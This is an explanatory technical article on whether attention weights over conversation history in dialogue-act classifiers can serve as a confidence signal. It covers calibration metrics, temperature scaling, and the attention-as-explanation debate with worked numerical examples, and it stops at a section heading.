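# Attention weights over conversation history as a confidence signal in neural classifiers

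## How a classifier weighs a conversation and how its confidence is measured

Attention weights are numbers that some neural networks compute to combine the parts of an input into a single representation. They are never negative and they sum to one, so each can be read as a share. In a classifier that labels a person's latest turn in a conversation, the parts may be that turn and the turns before it, which are called the conversation history. Each prediction then comes with one weight per turn, which a developer can print next to the label.

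Readers may take a large attention weight on a turn as a sign that the classifier relied on that turn. They may also take weights concentrated on one or two turns as a sign that the classifier is confident, or even right, and weights spread across the conversation as a sign of doubt. Whether these inferences hold depends on how the classifier computes its labels and on what "confident" means.

### Why "Yeah" needs the turn before it

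A dialogue act is what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking, answering, stating or apologising. Much of the work on classifying dialogue acts uses Switchboard, a corpus of telephone calls between pairs of strangers on topics of general interest. Stolcke, Ries and colleagues, in *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, describe how eight linguistics students labelled 1,155 of these calls, about 205,000 utterances, with a set of 42 acts. Statements make up 36 per cent of the utterances. Backchannels, such as the "uh-huh" or "right" a listener says to show that the speaker should go on, make up 19 per cent, and yes-answers about 1 per cent. Each utterance is a sentence-like unit that classifiers usually treat as a turn, though a speaker may produce several before the other person talks.

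In one of the calls, a speaker says "Yeah" after the remark "so you're a senior now", and the label is yes-answer. Three utterances later the same speaker says "Yeah" after "Oh, good for you", and the label is backchannel. A classifier that saw only the word would do best to label it a backchannel, because "yeah" accounts for 34 per cent of backchannels, or roughly 6 per cent of all utterances, while yes-answers of every wording make up about 1 per cent. The previous turn changes these odds, since yes-answers follow 30 per cent of yes-no questions and backchannels follow 26 per cent of statements.

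"Right" can also be either an agreement or a backchannel, as Ortega and Vu (2017) point out in *Neural-based Context Representation Learning for Dialog Act Classification*. In *Conversational Analysis using Utterance-level Attention-based Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bothe, Magg and colleagues (2018) found that a classifier given only single utterances mislabelled 33 yes-answers in the Switchboard test set as backchannels, while one also given the preceding turns labelled all 33 correctly.

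Across a whole corpus, context matters less than the "Yeah" example might suggest. The statistical classifier of Stolcke and colleagues reached 54.3 per cent accuracy using only the words of each utterance. Adding information about how common each act is raised this to 68.2 per cent, and adding which act tends to follow which raised it by only another 2.4 points. Many utterances can be classified from their wording alone (92.4 per cent of "uh-huh"s are backchannels), and the history is useful for the short, ambiguous ones.

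### The attention step

A neural classifier with attention over turns first converts each utterance into a vector (a list of numbers) called the turn's hidden state, written $h_i$ for turn $i$. In many designs, a recurrent network produces the hidden states by processing the turns in sequence, so $h_i$ contains some information about neighbouring turns as well as turn $i$ itself.

A small trained function maps each hidden state to a single number, the score $e_i$. Ortega and Vu used about the simplest function there is, a weighted sum of the entries of the vector. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give a common alternative, in which the vector first passes through a small neural layer. Scores can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called the softmax converts them into attention weights:

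$$a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, so no turn gets a weight of exactly zero, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the weights, so a turn's weight depends only on the differences between its score and those of the other turns.

The network then multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results:

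$$v = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

*Attention in Natural Language Processing* (Galassi, Lippi and Torroni, 2019), a survey of attention variants, calls this sum the context vector. It also describes a more general scheme in which the network computes the scores from one version of each input (the keys) and takes the weighted sum of another version (the values). In the plain classifier, the hidden states serve as both keys and values.

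A last layer computes one number $z_c$ from $v$ for each class $c$, here each dialogue act, and a second softmax converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_d \exp(z_d)}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. It applies softmax twice, so it produces two lists of positive numbers that each sum to one: attention weights, which set how much each turn contributes to the mixture, and class probabilities. Only the class probabilities refer to the label, so an attention weight of 0.60 on a turn does not mean that any label has a 0.60 probability of being correct.

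Developers usually train the classifier by supplying the correct label for each utterance and adjusting all the parameters together to raise that label's probability. They do not mark which turns were important, so the attention weights end up at whatever values helped the classifier predict the correct labels.

The benefit of attention depends on the classifier's design. On Switchboard, Ortega and Vu obtained 71.3 per cent accuracy from the current utterance alone. Adding earlier utterances raised this to 72.4 per cent when they applied attention directly to the utterance vectors, and to 72.6 per cent when they simply joined the utterances. A recurrent network over the turns reached 73.1 per cent without attention and 73.8 per cent with attention on its outputs. Their best classifier therefore spread its attention weights over hidden states that already held information from several turns,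 and it needed only two turns of history to reach that accuracy.

A dialogue classifier can apply attention to words instead of turns. Raheja and Tetreault (2019), in *Dialogue Act Classification with Context-Aware Self-Attention*, applied it to the words within each utterance and used a recurrent network to carry context from turn to turn. Their classifier reached 82.9 per cent accuracy on Switchboard, close to the 84 per cent agreement between human labellers, but its attention weights rank words, so they do not measure how much an earlier turn counted.

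A transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and large language models, repeats the attention step in each of its layers. Within a layer, several attention heads run in parallel, each with its own scores. The positions are usually words or pieces of words, and each position has its own set of weights over the others. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads therefore computes 144 tables of weights for a single input. To get one number per turn, an analyst has to choose or average heads and layers, then add up the weights for the words in each turn, and different choices can give different numbers. A model has a single list of weights over turns only if its designer built one attention step for that purpose, on top of either a transformer or a simpler network.

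Large language models can also label dialogue acts from a written prompt. *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI* (2025) reports 80 per cent accuracy for GPT-4, which received definitions of four acts and the two preceding turns. With Switchboard's full set of acts the task is harder: in *A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation* (2025) the best configuration of GPT-4o reached a weighted F1 of 0.61 on 260 utterances. (F1 combines the share of a class's predicted labels that are right with the share of its true cases that the classifier finds; the weighted version averages over classes by how common they are.)

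### An invented example

In an invented example, a classifier has to label the turn "Yeah" as either a yes-answer or a backchannel. The previous turn is a yes-no question, and three older turns come before it. The scores are 2.485 for "Yeah", 1.609 for the question and 0 for each older turn. Their exponentials are 12, 5, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives attention weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05.

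| Turn | Attention weight | Margin for "yes-answer" over "backchannel" | Weight × margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yeah" (current turn) | 0.60 | −1 | −0.60 |
| Yes-no question just before it | 0.25 | +8 | +2.00 |
| Older turn | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Older turn | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Older turn | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +1.40 |

The margins come from the last layer. Suppose it is a linear readout, in which the number for each class is a weighted sum of the entries of $v$, with class weights $w_c$ and no constant term. The difference between the two classes then splits into one term per turn:

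$$z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{back}} = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{back}}) \cdot \sum_i a_i h_i = \sum_i a_i m_i$$

Here $m_i = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{back}}) \cdot h_i$ is the margin of turn $i$, which measures how strongly its hidden state favours "yes-answer" over "backchannel" before the attention weight scales it. "Yeah" has a margin of −1, which slightly favours "backchannel" and is consistent with how often the word is used that way. The question has a margin of +8, and the older turns favour neither act.

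The total is 1.4. With two classes, the softmax reduces to $1/(1 + \exp(-1.4))$, so the probability of "yes-answer" is 0.80 and that of "backchannel" is 0.20. Many real classifiers put a nonlinear function between the mixture and the classes, so the total no longer splits into a separate term for each turn.

### Three things called confidence

In the technical sense, the confidence of this prediction is 0.80, the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) takes the highest softmax probability as a neural classifier's confidence, and *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) defines confidence the same way for large language models that classify text.

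A classifier's confidence in a label is different from the probability that the label is right, which cannot be measured from a single prediction. Measuring it requires collecting many predictions with a confidence near 0.80 and counting how many match the true labels. The share may be 80 per cent, or it may be 65. A "true" label is one that human labellers chose, and the Switchboard labellers agreed with one another only 84 per cent of the time. A single emotion label can also hide a mixture, because an utterance can be sad and angry at once, as *Emotion as a Distribution* (Lin, Yang and Chen, 2026) argues.

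People also use "confidence" to mean an impression of decisiveness. Someone who sees the five weights as a bar chart sees one tall bar, one less than half as tall, and three very short ones, and may conclude that the classifier was decisive. That impression comes only from the weights over turns, since the chart shows neither the probability of 0.80 nor any record of past errors.

### Calibration

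A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means that $P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$.

The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, counting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

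$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

If a classifier makes 100 predictions, all at 0.9 confidence, and 80 are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10, and so is the expected calibration error. If it makes another 100 predictions at 0.6 and 65 are correct, that bin has a gap of 0.05, and the error over all 200 is 0.075. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the error doesn't show this because the formula uses absolute values. The result also depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and warn that estimates of the error can be strongly biased. Figures from different studies are therefore only roughly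 comparable.

A softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, but they may not match how often the classifier is correct. Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of 4 to 10 per cent for most of the image and text classifiers they tested. For text, the errors were 8.0 per cent on newsgroup articles and 6.6 per cent on film reviews classified as positive or negative, but only 0.9 per cent on Reuters news. They attribute part of the problem to training. Even after a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, moving the probabilities closer to one still improves the training objective, and a large network has the capacity to keep doing this.

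Later results are more mixed. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models and found that several of the newer families, including some transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated. For text, *HypeLoRA* (2026) treats it as well established that transformers are often poorly calibrated, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites Desai and Durrett's finding that BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated after fine-tuning. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* reports that modern large language models tend to be overconfident, and that substantially fewer than 90 per cent of their predictions above 0.9 may be correct. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), which sorts texts into four classes, the trained encoders had an average calibration error between 0.046 and 0.058 on familiar kinds of text and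 between 0.057 and 0.065 on unfamiliar ones. The architecture alone does not determine the size or direction of the error, so a developer who wants to use the softmax probability as a chance of being right has to check it on labelled data from the conversations at hand.

The standard fix for miscalibrated confidence is temperature scaling, which divides every class number $z_c$ by a constant $T$, fitted on held-out data, before the final softmax. In the invented example, $T = 2$ halves the total margin to 0.7 and lowers the probability of "yes-answer" from 0.80 to 0.67. The predicted class stays the same. The attention weights also stay the same, because the division happens after the attention step. On the film reviews, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the calibration error from 6.6 to 1.8 per cent.

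### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A classifier can be well calibrated even when its confidence doesn't show which predictions to distrust. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of a class. If 60 per cent of the "Yeah" turns in a collection are backchannels, a classifier that answers "backchannel, 0.6" every time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same for the 40 per cent it gets wrong as for the rest.

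The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. If three correct predictions have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the correct prediction ranks higher in five of the six pairs, all but the pair of 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A classifier whose confidence is always 0.6 scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the AUROC, because it preserves the order of the confidences.

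When a system acts on its doubtful cases, its confidence scores must rank cases well by how likely they are to be right. *When to Call an LLM* (Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues, 2026, all from the contact-centre company Five9) describes a classifier of emotions in conversation that passes a turn to GPT-4o-mini whenever its own confidence falls below a threshold. The classifier is a combination of decision trees, not a neural network. It represents the history by the plain average of the five preceding utterances, so it has no attention weights and relies on the predicted probability alone. On IEMOCAP, a standard set of dialogues with emotion labels, it passed on 18.8 per cent of the turns, and weighted F1 rose from 0.595 to 0.620, although GPT-4o-mini alone scored at most 0.536. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same labelled data, which probably exaggerates the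 gain. They report that the classifier's confidence is well calibrated and, where it errs, slightly too low.

AUROC can be computed from any score that ranks predictions, even if the score is not a probability. A researcher can therefore compute it for the largest attention weight, or for a measure of how widely the weights spread, such as attention entropy, and compare the result with the AUROC of the softmax probability on the same predictions. To compare them by expected calibration error, the researcher must first fit a rule that converts the attention measure into a probability that the label is correct.

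## The claim and the argument behind it

Comparing an attention measure with the softmax probability makes sense only if there is some reason to expect attention weights to carry information about confidence. For conversations, Bothe and colleagues (2018) come closest to giving such a reason. They show attention weights over turns and predicted probabilities for the same utterances.

### Attention over five utterances

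Bothe and colleagues trained their classifiers on 1,115 Switchboard conversations (196,258 utterances) and tested them on 19 others (4,186 utterances). The classifiers assigned each utterance one of 42 dialogue acts, using that utterance and the four before it as input. The researchers left out later utterances because a dialogue system in a live conversation does not have them yet.

Bothe and colleagues turned each utterance into a vector in two ways. They ran its characters through a language model trained on about 80 million Amazon product reviews, which gave 4,096 numbers per utterance, and they averaged ready-made vectors for its words, which gave 300. A recurrent network then processed the five vectors forwards and backwards, with 64 units in each direction, so each hidden state $h_i$ had 128 entries. They chose two directions because a network that runs only forwards ends at the current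 utterance and might attend mostly to it.

The attention step was the one described earlier, except in how it computed the scores and the final mixture:

$$e_i = w \cdot \tanh(W h_i), \qquad v = \tanh\Big(\sum_i a_i h_i\Big)$$

where training sets $W$ and $w$, and $\tanh$ squeezes each entry of a vector into the range from −1 to 1. The baseline was a simple feed-forward network that received only the current utterance.

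| Input to the classifier | Accuracy without context (%) | Accuracy with context (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Character-based vectors | 71.84 | 76.47 |
| Averaged word vectors | 71.73 | 75.43 |
| Both, joined into one vector | 70.83 | 76.15 |
| Average of the first two models' predictions | 71.85 | 76.84 |
| Average of all three models' predictions | 71.97 | 77.42 |

Averaging the predictions of three models gave the best accuracy, 77.42 per cent, compared with 71.97 per cent without context. Each model computes its own attention weights, so that result does not come from a single list of weights. The best model with a single list reached 76.47 per cent.

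Adding context also introduced some errors. Bothe and colleagues counted 330 test utterances that the context model labelled correctly and the baseline did not, but the overall gain of 5.45 points amounts to only about 228 utterances. If both figures come from the same pair of models, the context model mislabelled roughly 100 utterances that the baseline got right.

The gain did not require attention. Bothe's doctoral thesis, *Conversational Language Learning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), reports that a plain recurrent network without attention averaged 77.34 per cent over ten runs, using the character-based vectors and three preceding utterances. The attention layer was meant mainly to show how much each utterance counted.

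### What the authors concluded from the weights

Bothe and colleagues interpret the attention weights as the contributions of the utterances because the final representation is a weighted sum of the hidden states. They add that this reading requires the weights to sum to one. On average, the current utterance had the largest weight, followed by the nearest preceding utterances, and this pattern held when they averaged over ten training runs. They also state in the abstract that the nearest utterances contribute more when the current one is short, but they do not break down the weights by length in the paper.

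The weights probably differed only slightly. The scales on the thesis's versions of the charts stop at about 0.30, and five equal weights would be 0.20 each. If the differences were small, these classifiers reached about 76 per cent accuracy with attention that was spread fairly evenly on average.

Accuracy figures from the thesis broadly support the average pattern. Without context, the character-based classifier reached 73.96 per cent (a higher baseline than in the 2018 paper). With a recurrent network, accuracy was 76.57 per cent with one preceding utterance, 76.81 with two, 77.34 with three and 77.28 with four. Most of the benefit came from the nearest utterance, which is consistent with the weights. *Local Contextual Attention with Hierarchical Structure for Dialogue Act Recognition* (2020) also varies dialogue length and measures performance directly. Such tests show how useful context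 is over a whole corpus, but not whether the weights for a particular "Yeah" identify the turn that decided its label.

Bothe and colleagues separately report that the context model gave higher probabilities to its predicted classes than the baseline did, and they illustrate this with a chart of 30 sets of utterances that covers 8 of the 42 acts. In the abstract, they credit the higher confidence to "context-based learning" and do not connect it to the attention weights. The two models differ in their input, recurrent network and attention layer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention. Higher confidence is also not an improvement in itself. The context model's accuracy was about five percentage points higher, which would justify an average confidence about five points higher if both models were well calibrated, but the paper reports neither average confidence nor calibration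 error.

The same figure shows the weights for the same 30 sets directly below the probabilities, so a reader could easily connect the two. Bothe and colleagues did not check whether sets with more concentrated weights had higher probabilities, or whether the weights differed between correct and incorrect predictions.

In a companion paper, *Discourse-Wizard*, Bothe, Magg and colleagues (2018) describe an online demonstration that printed a confidence next to every label. It used a context model without attention, which took the two preceding utterances into account. They list the outputs of this model and a single-utterance model for nine example utterances. Context raised the confidence in six cases, lowered it in two and left it the same in one. In the unchanged case, "Yeah" after "You never think about that do you?", context corrected the label from backchannel to yes-answer, but the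 confidence stayed at 0.69. As future work, they suggest that attention could help to judge the importance of words "and perhaps also of the utterances", but they do not propose it as a measure of confidence.

Bothe puts the claim about contribution more strongly in the thesis, writing that attention helped to determine how much the preceding utterances "actually contribute". He also calls the context model more reliable based on its confidence values. But the chapter on dialogue acts treats weights and confidence in separate sections, and neither section relates the two.

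In one of the thesis's examples, a speaker asks "do you live right in the city itself?" and the other answers "No". Bothe observes that the context classifier seems to label the answer by giving more weight to the question. But his table of predictions shows that the single-utterance classifier, which has no access to the question, also labelled this "No" as a no-answer. The context classifier may still have used the question, but a large weight on the question does not by itself show whether it was necessary for the label.

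### The conjecture that links weights to confidence

Galassi and colleagues state the claim explicitly in their survey, in a section on using attention to evaluate models. They reason that attention is most useful when it excludes irrelevant elements and balances the relevant ones. Nearly uniform weights could then mean that the input contains nothing useful or that the model cannot pick out what is useful. Errors become more likely in both cases, so the distribution of the weights might measure a model's confidence on a given input.

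They suggest that such a measure could help users know when to be careful, and that a system combining a neural network with hand-written rules could rely less on the network when its attention looked uncertain. They also mention a healthcare model that uses its own uncertainty to avoid risky predictions, but they do not say that this uncertainty comes from attention weights.

Galassi and colleagues offer all this as speculation and report no experiment. Elsewhere in the survey, they say that whether attention can serve as explanation is still debated, and cite Jain and Wallace's finding that attention does not match other measures of importance.

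The sentence that names the possible signs of success is also hard to square with the reasoning before it. It begins "We speculate that a high entropy in the distribution" and goes on to name weights above some threshold as an alternative sign. The entropy of a list of attention weights is

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log_2 a_i$$

The entropy is zero when one turn has all the weight and highest when all weights are equal, which for five turns gives $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. The weights in the invented example have an entropy of 1.59 bits. High entropy therefore means diffuse attention, which the survey has just described as a sign of failure. The other proposed sign, a weight above a threshold, indicates the opposite, concentrated attention. If one of five turns has a weight of 0.60, the entropy cannot exceed 1.77 bits. "High" may be a slip for "low", since only low entropy fits the rest of the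 passage. Without that correction, the sentence cannot be cited in support of focused attention.

### "Confident" attention heads

Research on attention also uses the word "confidence" with a different meaning. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied transformers that translate from English. For each of the 48 attention heads in the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, they recorded the largest weight at every token (a word or piece of a word), ignoring the end-of-sentence marker. They call the average of these weights over a set of sentences the head's confidence. A confident head therefore usually puts most of its weight on a single token.

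They expected confident heads to be important for translation. To measure importance, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score of the model's top choice back through the network and assigns each head a share of it. The shares agreed "to a reasonable extent" with the heads' confidence. The one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which had a low average maximum weight. This head attended to rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, its largest weight fell on the rarest word in 66 per cent of the sentences tested and on one of the two rarest in 83 per cent.

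In a second experiment, Voita and colleagues removed heads while continuing to train the encoder. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered translation quality by only 0.15 points of BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. Heads with an identifiable function were removed last. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) takes such results as evidence of redundancy among heads, and cites newer work in which a head's effect depends on context.

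This confidence is a property of a head, averaged over many sentences, and the importance is the head's importance to the model's output. Neither measure depends on whether a translation is correct. Many of the most confident heads mainly attended to the next or the previous token, with average maximum weights above 0.8. A head that does this in nearly every sentence has concentrated weights in easy and hard sentences alike, so its concentration can help very little in predicting which translations will be wrong.

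### The argument in three premises

None of these works states a complete argument from concentrated weights to confidence. Put together as favourably as possible, their ideas give the following one:

1. A turn's attention weight measures its contribution to the prediction.
2. When the weights concentrate on a few turns, the classifier has located clear evidence for a label in those turns.
3. A classifier that has located clear evidence gives its label a higher probability and is more often right.

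Therefore, concentrated weights signal a confident and probably correct prediction.

The best support for the argument comes from how training sets the weights. In the linear case described earlier, let $M = \sum_i a_i m_i$ be the total of the weighted margins. If the hidden states and the last layer stay fixed, the effect on the total of a small increase in the score of turn $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial e_j} = a_j\,(m_j - M)$$

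Raising a turn's score therefore helps the correct label only if that turn favours the label more than the current mixture does. In the invented example, with a total of 1.4, the value is $0.25 \times (8 - 1.4) = 1.65$ for the yes-no question and $0.60 \times (-1 - 1.4) = -1.44$ for "Yeah". If the correct label is "yes-answer", training will shift weight from "Yeah" to the question. Over many examples, such shifts could teach the classifier to concentrate its weights whenever a conversation contains a decisive turn.

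Attention weights measure contributions only if each turn affects the output solely through its own weighted hidden state, and that hidden state mainly represents that turn. The margins must also be similar in size and direction, or a small weight can have a large effect. In the invented example, the margins differ so much that the question decides the label with less than half the weight of "Yeah". Some architectures violate the first condition by design. Raheja and Tetreault use a summary of the earlier conversation to compute the scores for the words of the current utterance, so earlier turns influence the prediction without receiving any weight.

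**Concentration as a sign of clear evidence** requires that large score differences occur when a few turns strongly favour a label and rarely otherwise. But attention weights sum to one, so they must be assigned to some turns even if none is informative. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model with several heads, that heads which do not focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones. The same constraint applies to a single attention step over turns. Suppose one turn has a weight of 0.92 and a margin of 0.2, and the other four have margins of zero. The weight is concentrated on one turn, but the weighted total is 0.184 and the probability of the favoured act is 0.55.

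The reverse can happen when the evidence is spread across turns. If all five turns have a margin of 3, the total is 3 whatever the weights are, and the probability is 0.95. The derivative above is then zero for every turn, so training does not push the weights away from equal shares. The classifier would make a confident prediction with diffuse attention, so the premise also depends on the evidence usually being in one or two turns of a conversation.

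The step from clear evidence to a confident and correct label combines two claims. The first is that the probability rises with the evidence, which is close to a matter of arithmetic, at least in the linear case. The second is that the label is more often right, which depends on whether the evidence indicates the correct label in new conversations as it did in training. An example from the online demonstration shows the difference. A speaker who is asked whether they play a musical instrument replies, "No, I don't play any. I used to." The single-utterance model labelled this a statement with a confidence of 0.94, presumably because it is worded like one. The model with context labelled it a negative answer, which Bothe and colleagues give as the correct label, with a confidence of only 0.27.

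Even if all the premises hold as general tendencies, the conclusion may fail, because correlations do not simply pass along a chain. If concentration has a correlation of $r$ with the clarity of the evidence, and clarity has a correlation of $s$ with correctness, the correlation between concentration and correctness can lie anywhere within

$$rs \pm \sqrt{(1 - r^2)(1 - s^2)}$$

If both correlations are 0.6, the correlation between concentrated attention and correct labels can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so it can be negative even though both links are fairly strong. To establish the conclusion, researchers have to compare concentration with confidence and correctness directly, one prediction at a time.

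## What it takes for a weight to explain a prediction

Testing whether a turn's attention weight measures its contribution requires a definition of contribution that does not refer to attention. A turn's contribution is how far it moves the classifier's output towards or away from the predicted label.

The output can be the probability of the predicted label or the margin between two labels. Probabilities flatten out near one, so a fall in the margin from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982. This makes contributions easier to compare using the margin.

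### Deleting a turn

Leave-one-turn-out is the most direct way to estimate a turn's contribution. The analyst deletes the turn, reruns the classifier and measures the change in its output. In the invented example, deleting the yes-no question leaves exponentials of 12, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 15, so the weights become 0.80 for "Yeah" and 0.067 for each of the three older turns. Only "Yeah" still has a non-zero margin, so the total falls from 1.4 to 0.80 × (−1) = −0.8. The probability of "yes-answer" falls from 0.80 to 0.31. The classifier now predicts "backchannel", which shows that the original label depended on the question.

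Removing "Yeah" from the weighted sum shows which way it pushed the output, though deleting it from the conversation would make little sense because it is the turn that needs a label. Without it in the sum, the question's weight rises to 0.625, the total to 5.0 and the probability of "yes-answer" to 0.99. So "Yeah", the turn with the largest attention weight, was pushing the output away from the predicted label.

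If deleting turn $j$ leaves the hidden states and scores of the other turns as they were, the effect on the total is

$$M - M_{-j} = \frac{a_j\,(m_j - M)}{1 - a_j}$$

where $M_{-j}$ is the total without turn $j$. This gives +2.2 for the question, −3.6 for "Yeah" and −0.07 for each older turn, which has a margin of zero but takes up some of the weight. Because $M$ is the weighted average of the margins, the terms $a_j(m_j - M)$ add up to zero over the conversation. Either all the effects are zero or some are positive and others negative. Attention weights are always positive, so they cannot match these effects for every turn.

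Leave-one-turn-out can miss evidence that several turns share. If all five turns have a margin of 3, deleting any one of them leaves the total at 3, so every turn appears to contribute nothing. Deleting a turn also changes which turns are adjacent. Without the question, "Yeah" follows whatever was said before the question, and the classifier's output may change because of that new pairing as well as the missing turn.

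The result also depends on how the analyst removes parts of the input. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed parts by cutting them out, by setting their attention weights to zero, and by replacing them with a blank marker. They averaged the results because an input with missing parts may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

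### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all turns, whereas leave-one-turn-out needs a new run for each turn. Since a turn enters the attention step as a vector, its gradient is also a vector, and the analyst has to reduce it to one number. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, list the usual choices: the average of the entries, the length of the vector, and "gradient times input", which multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the input and adds up the products. The length is never negative, but the other two can have either sign.

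In the invented example, gradient times input is simply weight × margin as long as the attention weights stay fixed. But changing a hidden state also changes its score, and therefore all the weights. If the score is a weighted sum of the entries of $h_j$ with no constant term, the full result is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j} \cdot h_j = a_j m_j + a_j\,(m_j - M)\,e_j$$

The added term is the effect of the score on the total, which also drives training, multiplied by the score itself.

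| Turn | Attention weight | Gradient × input, weights fixed | Gradient × input, weights free | Effect of leaving the turn out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yeah" (current turn) | 0.60 | −0.60 | −4.18 | −3.60 |
| Yes-no question | 0.25 | +2.00 | +4.65 | +2.20 |
| Each older turn | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 |

In all three estimates, the question supports "yes-answer" and "Yeah" opposes it, but the estimates differ on which turn had the larger effect. An analyst who ignored the signs would find that leave-one-turn-out ranks the turns in the same order as the attention weights, so the weights would seem to pass the test.

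### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how a model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince people whether or not they are faithful. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

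They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether it seems sensible, because someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Correct labels do not help either, since an explanation should also be faithful when the model is wrong. The claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", which some researchers have made about models with attention, also has to be tested.

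A study of sarcasm and humour shows how easily plausibility can be mistaken for evidence of faithfulness. In *Multi-modal Sarcasm Detection and Humor Classification in Code-mixed Conversations*, Bedi, Kumar and colleagues (2021) labelled about 15,000 utterances from an Indian television comedy whose characters mix Hindi and English. Their classifier computes attention weights over the current utterance and up to four before it, with separate weights for text and audio.

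In one scene, Maya says that she had a call about her uncle, and her husband asks, "Did he die?" The classifier correctly labels the question as humorous. For the text, it gives a weight of 0.74 to Maya's utterance and 0.26 to her husband's. For the audio, the weights are 0.39 and 0.61. Bedi and colleagues write that the distribution can be "justified by manual observation" because the words of the question are not funny without the context, while the speaker's excited voice is itself a clue.

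This is a reasonable account of why a person might laugh, but the classifier may have used something else. The network also passes on the current utterance's hidden state alongside the weighted sum, so that utterance can affect the label through a path with no attention weight. One could test faithfulness by deleting Maya's utterance and checking whether the probability of humour falls. Adding the attention step raised the text classifier's F1 for humour from 0.717 to 0.793, which is evidence that the step is useful over the whole test set but does not validate the two weights in this scene.

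Explanations can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the predictions. Similarly, concentrated attention could signal that a label is correct even if the weights poorly measured how much each part of the input contributed to it.

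### An explanation and the only explanation

Different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. In the invented example, the probability is 0.80 whenever eight times the question's weight minus the weight of "Yeah" equals 1.4. Five equal weights of 0.20 meet this condition, because 0.20 × 8 − 0.20 × 1 = 1.4. The classifier would therefore be as confident with its attention spread evenly as it is with 0.60 of the weight on one turn.

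The classifier used the weights 0.60 and 0.25 to compute its output, so they belong in an accurate description of the calculation. But the equal weights show that a different list could have produced the same output, and that "Yeah" did not need the largest share. Deleting the question changes the label to "backchannel" with either set of weights; with equal weights, it lowers the total to −0.25.

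*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found alternative attention weights that gave nearly the same predictions in trained classifiers, and took them as evidence against attention as an explanation. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that this conclusion depends on how one defines explanation. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) summarises that reply as "Existence does not entail exclusivity".

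Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, because any simplified account of a complex model will fail somewhere. For attention over turns, that means examining the steps between a turn and the output to find where the weight stops matching the turn's contribution.

### Hidden states mix neighbouring turns

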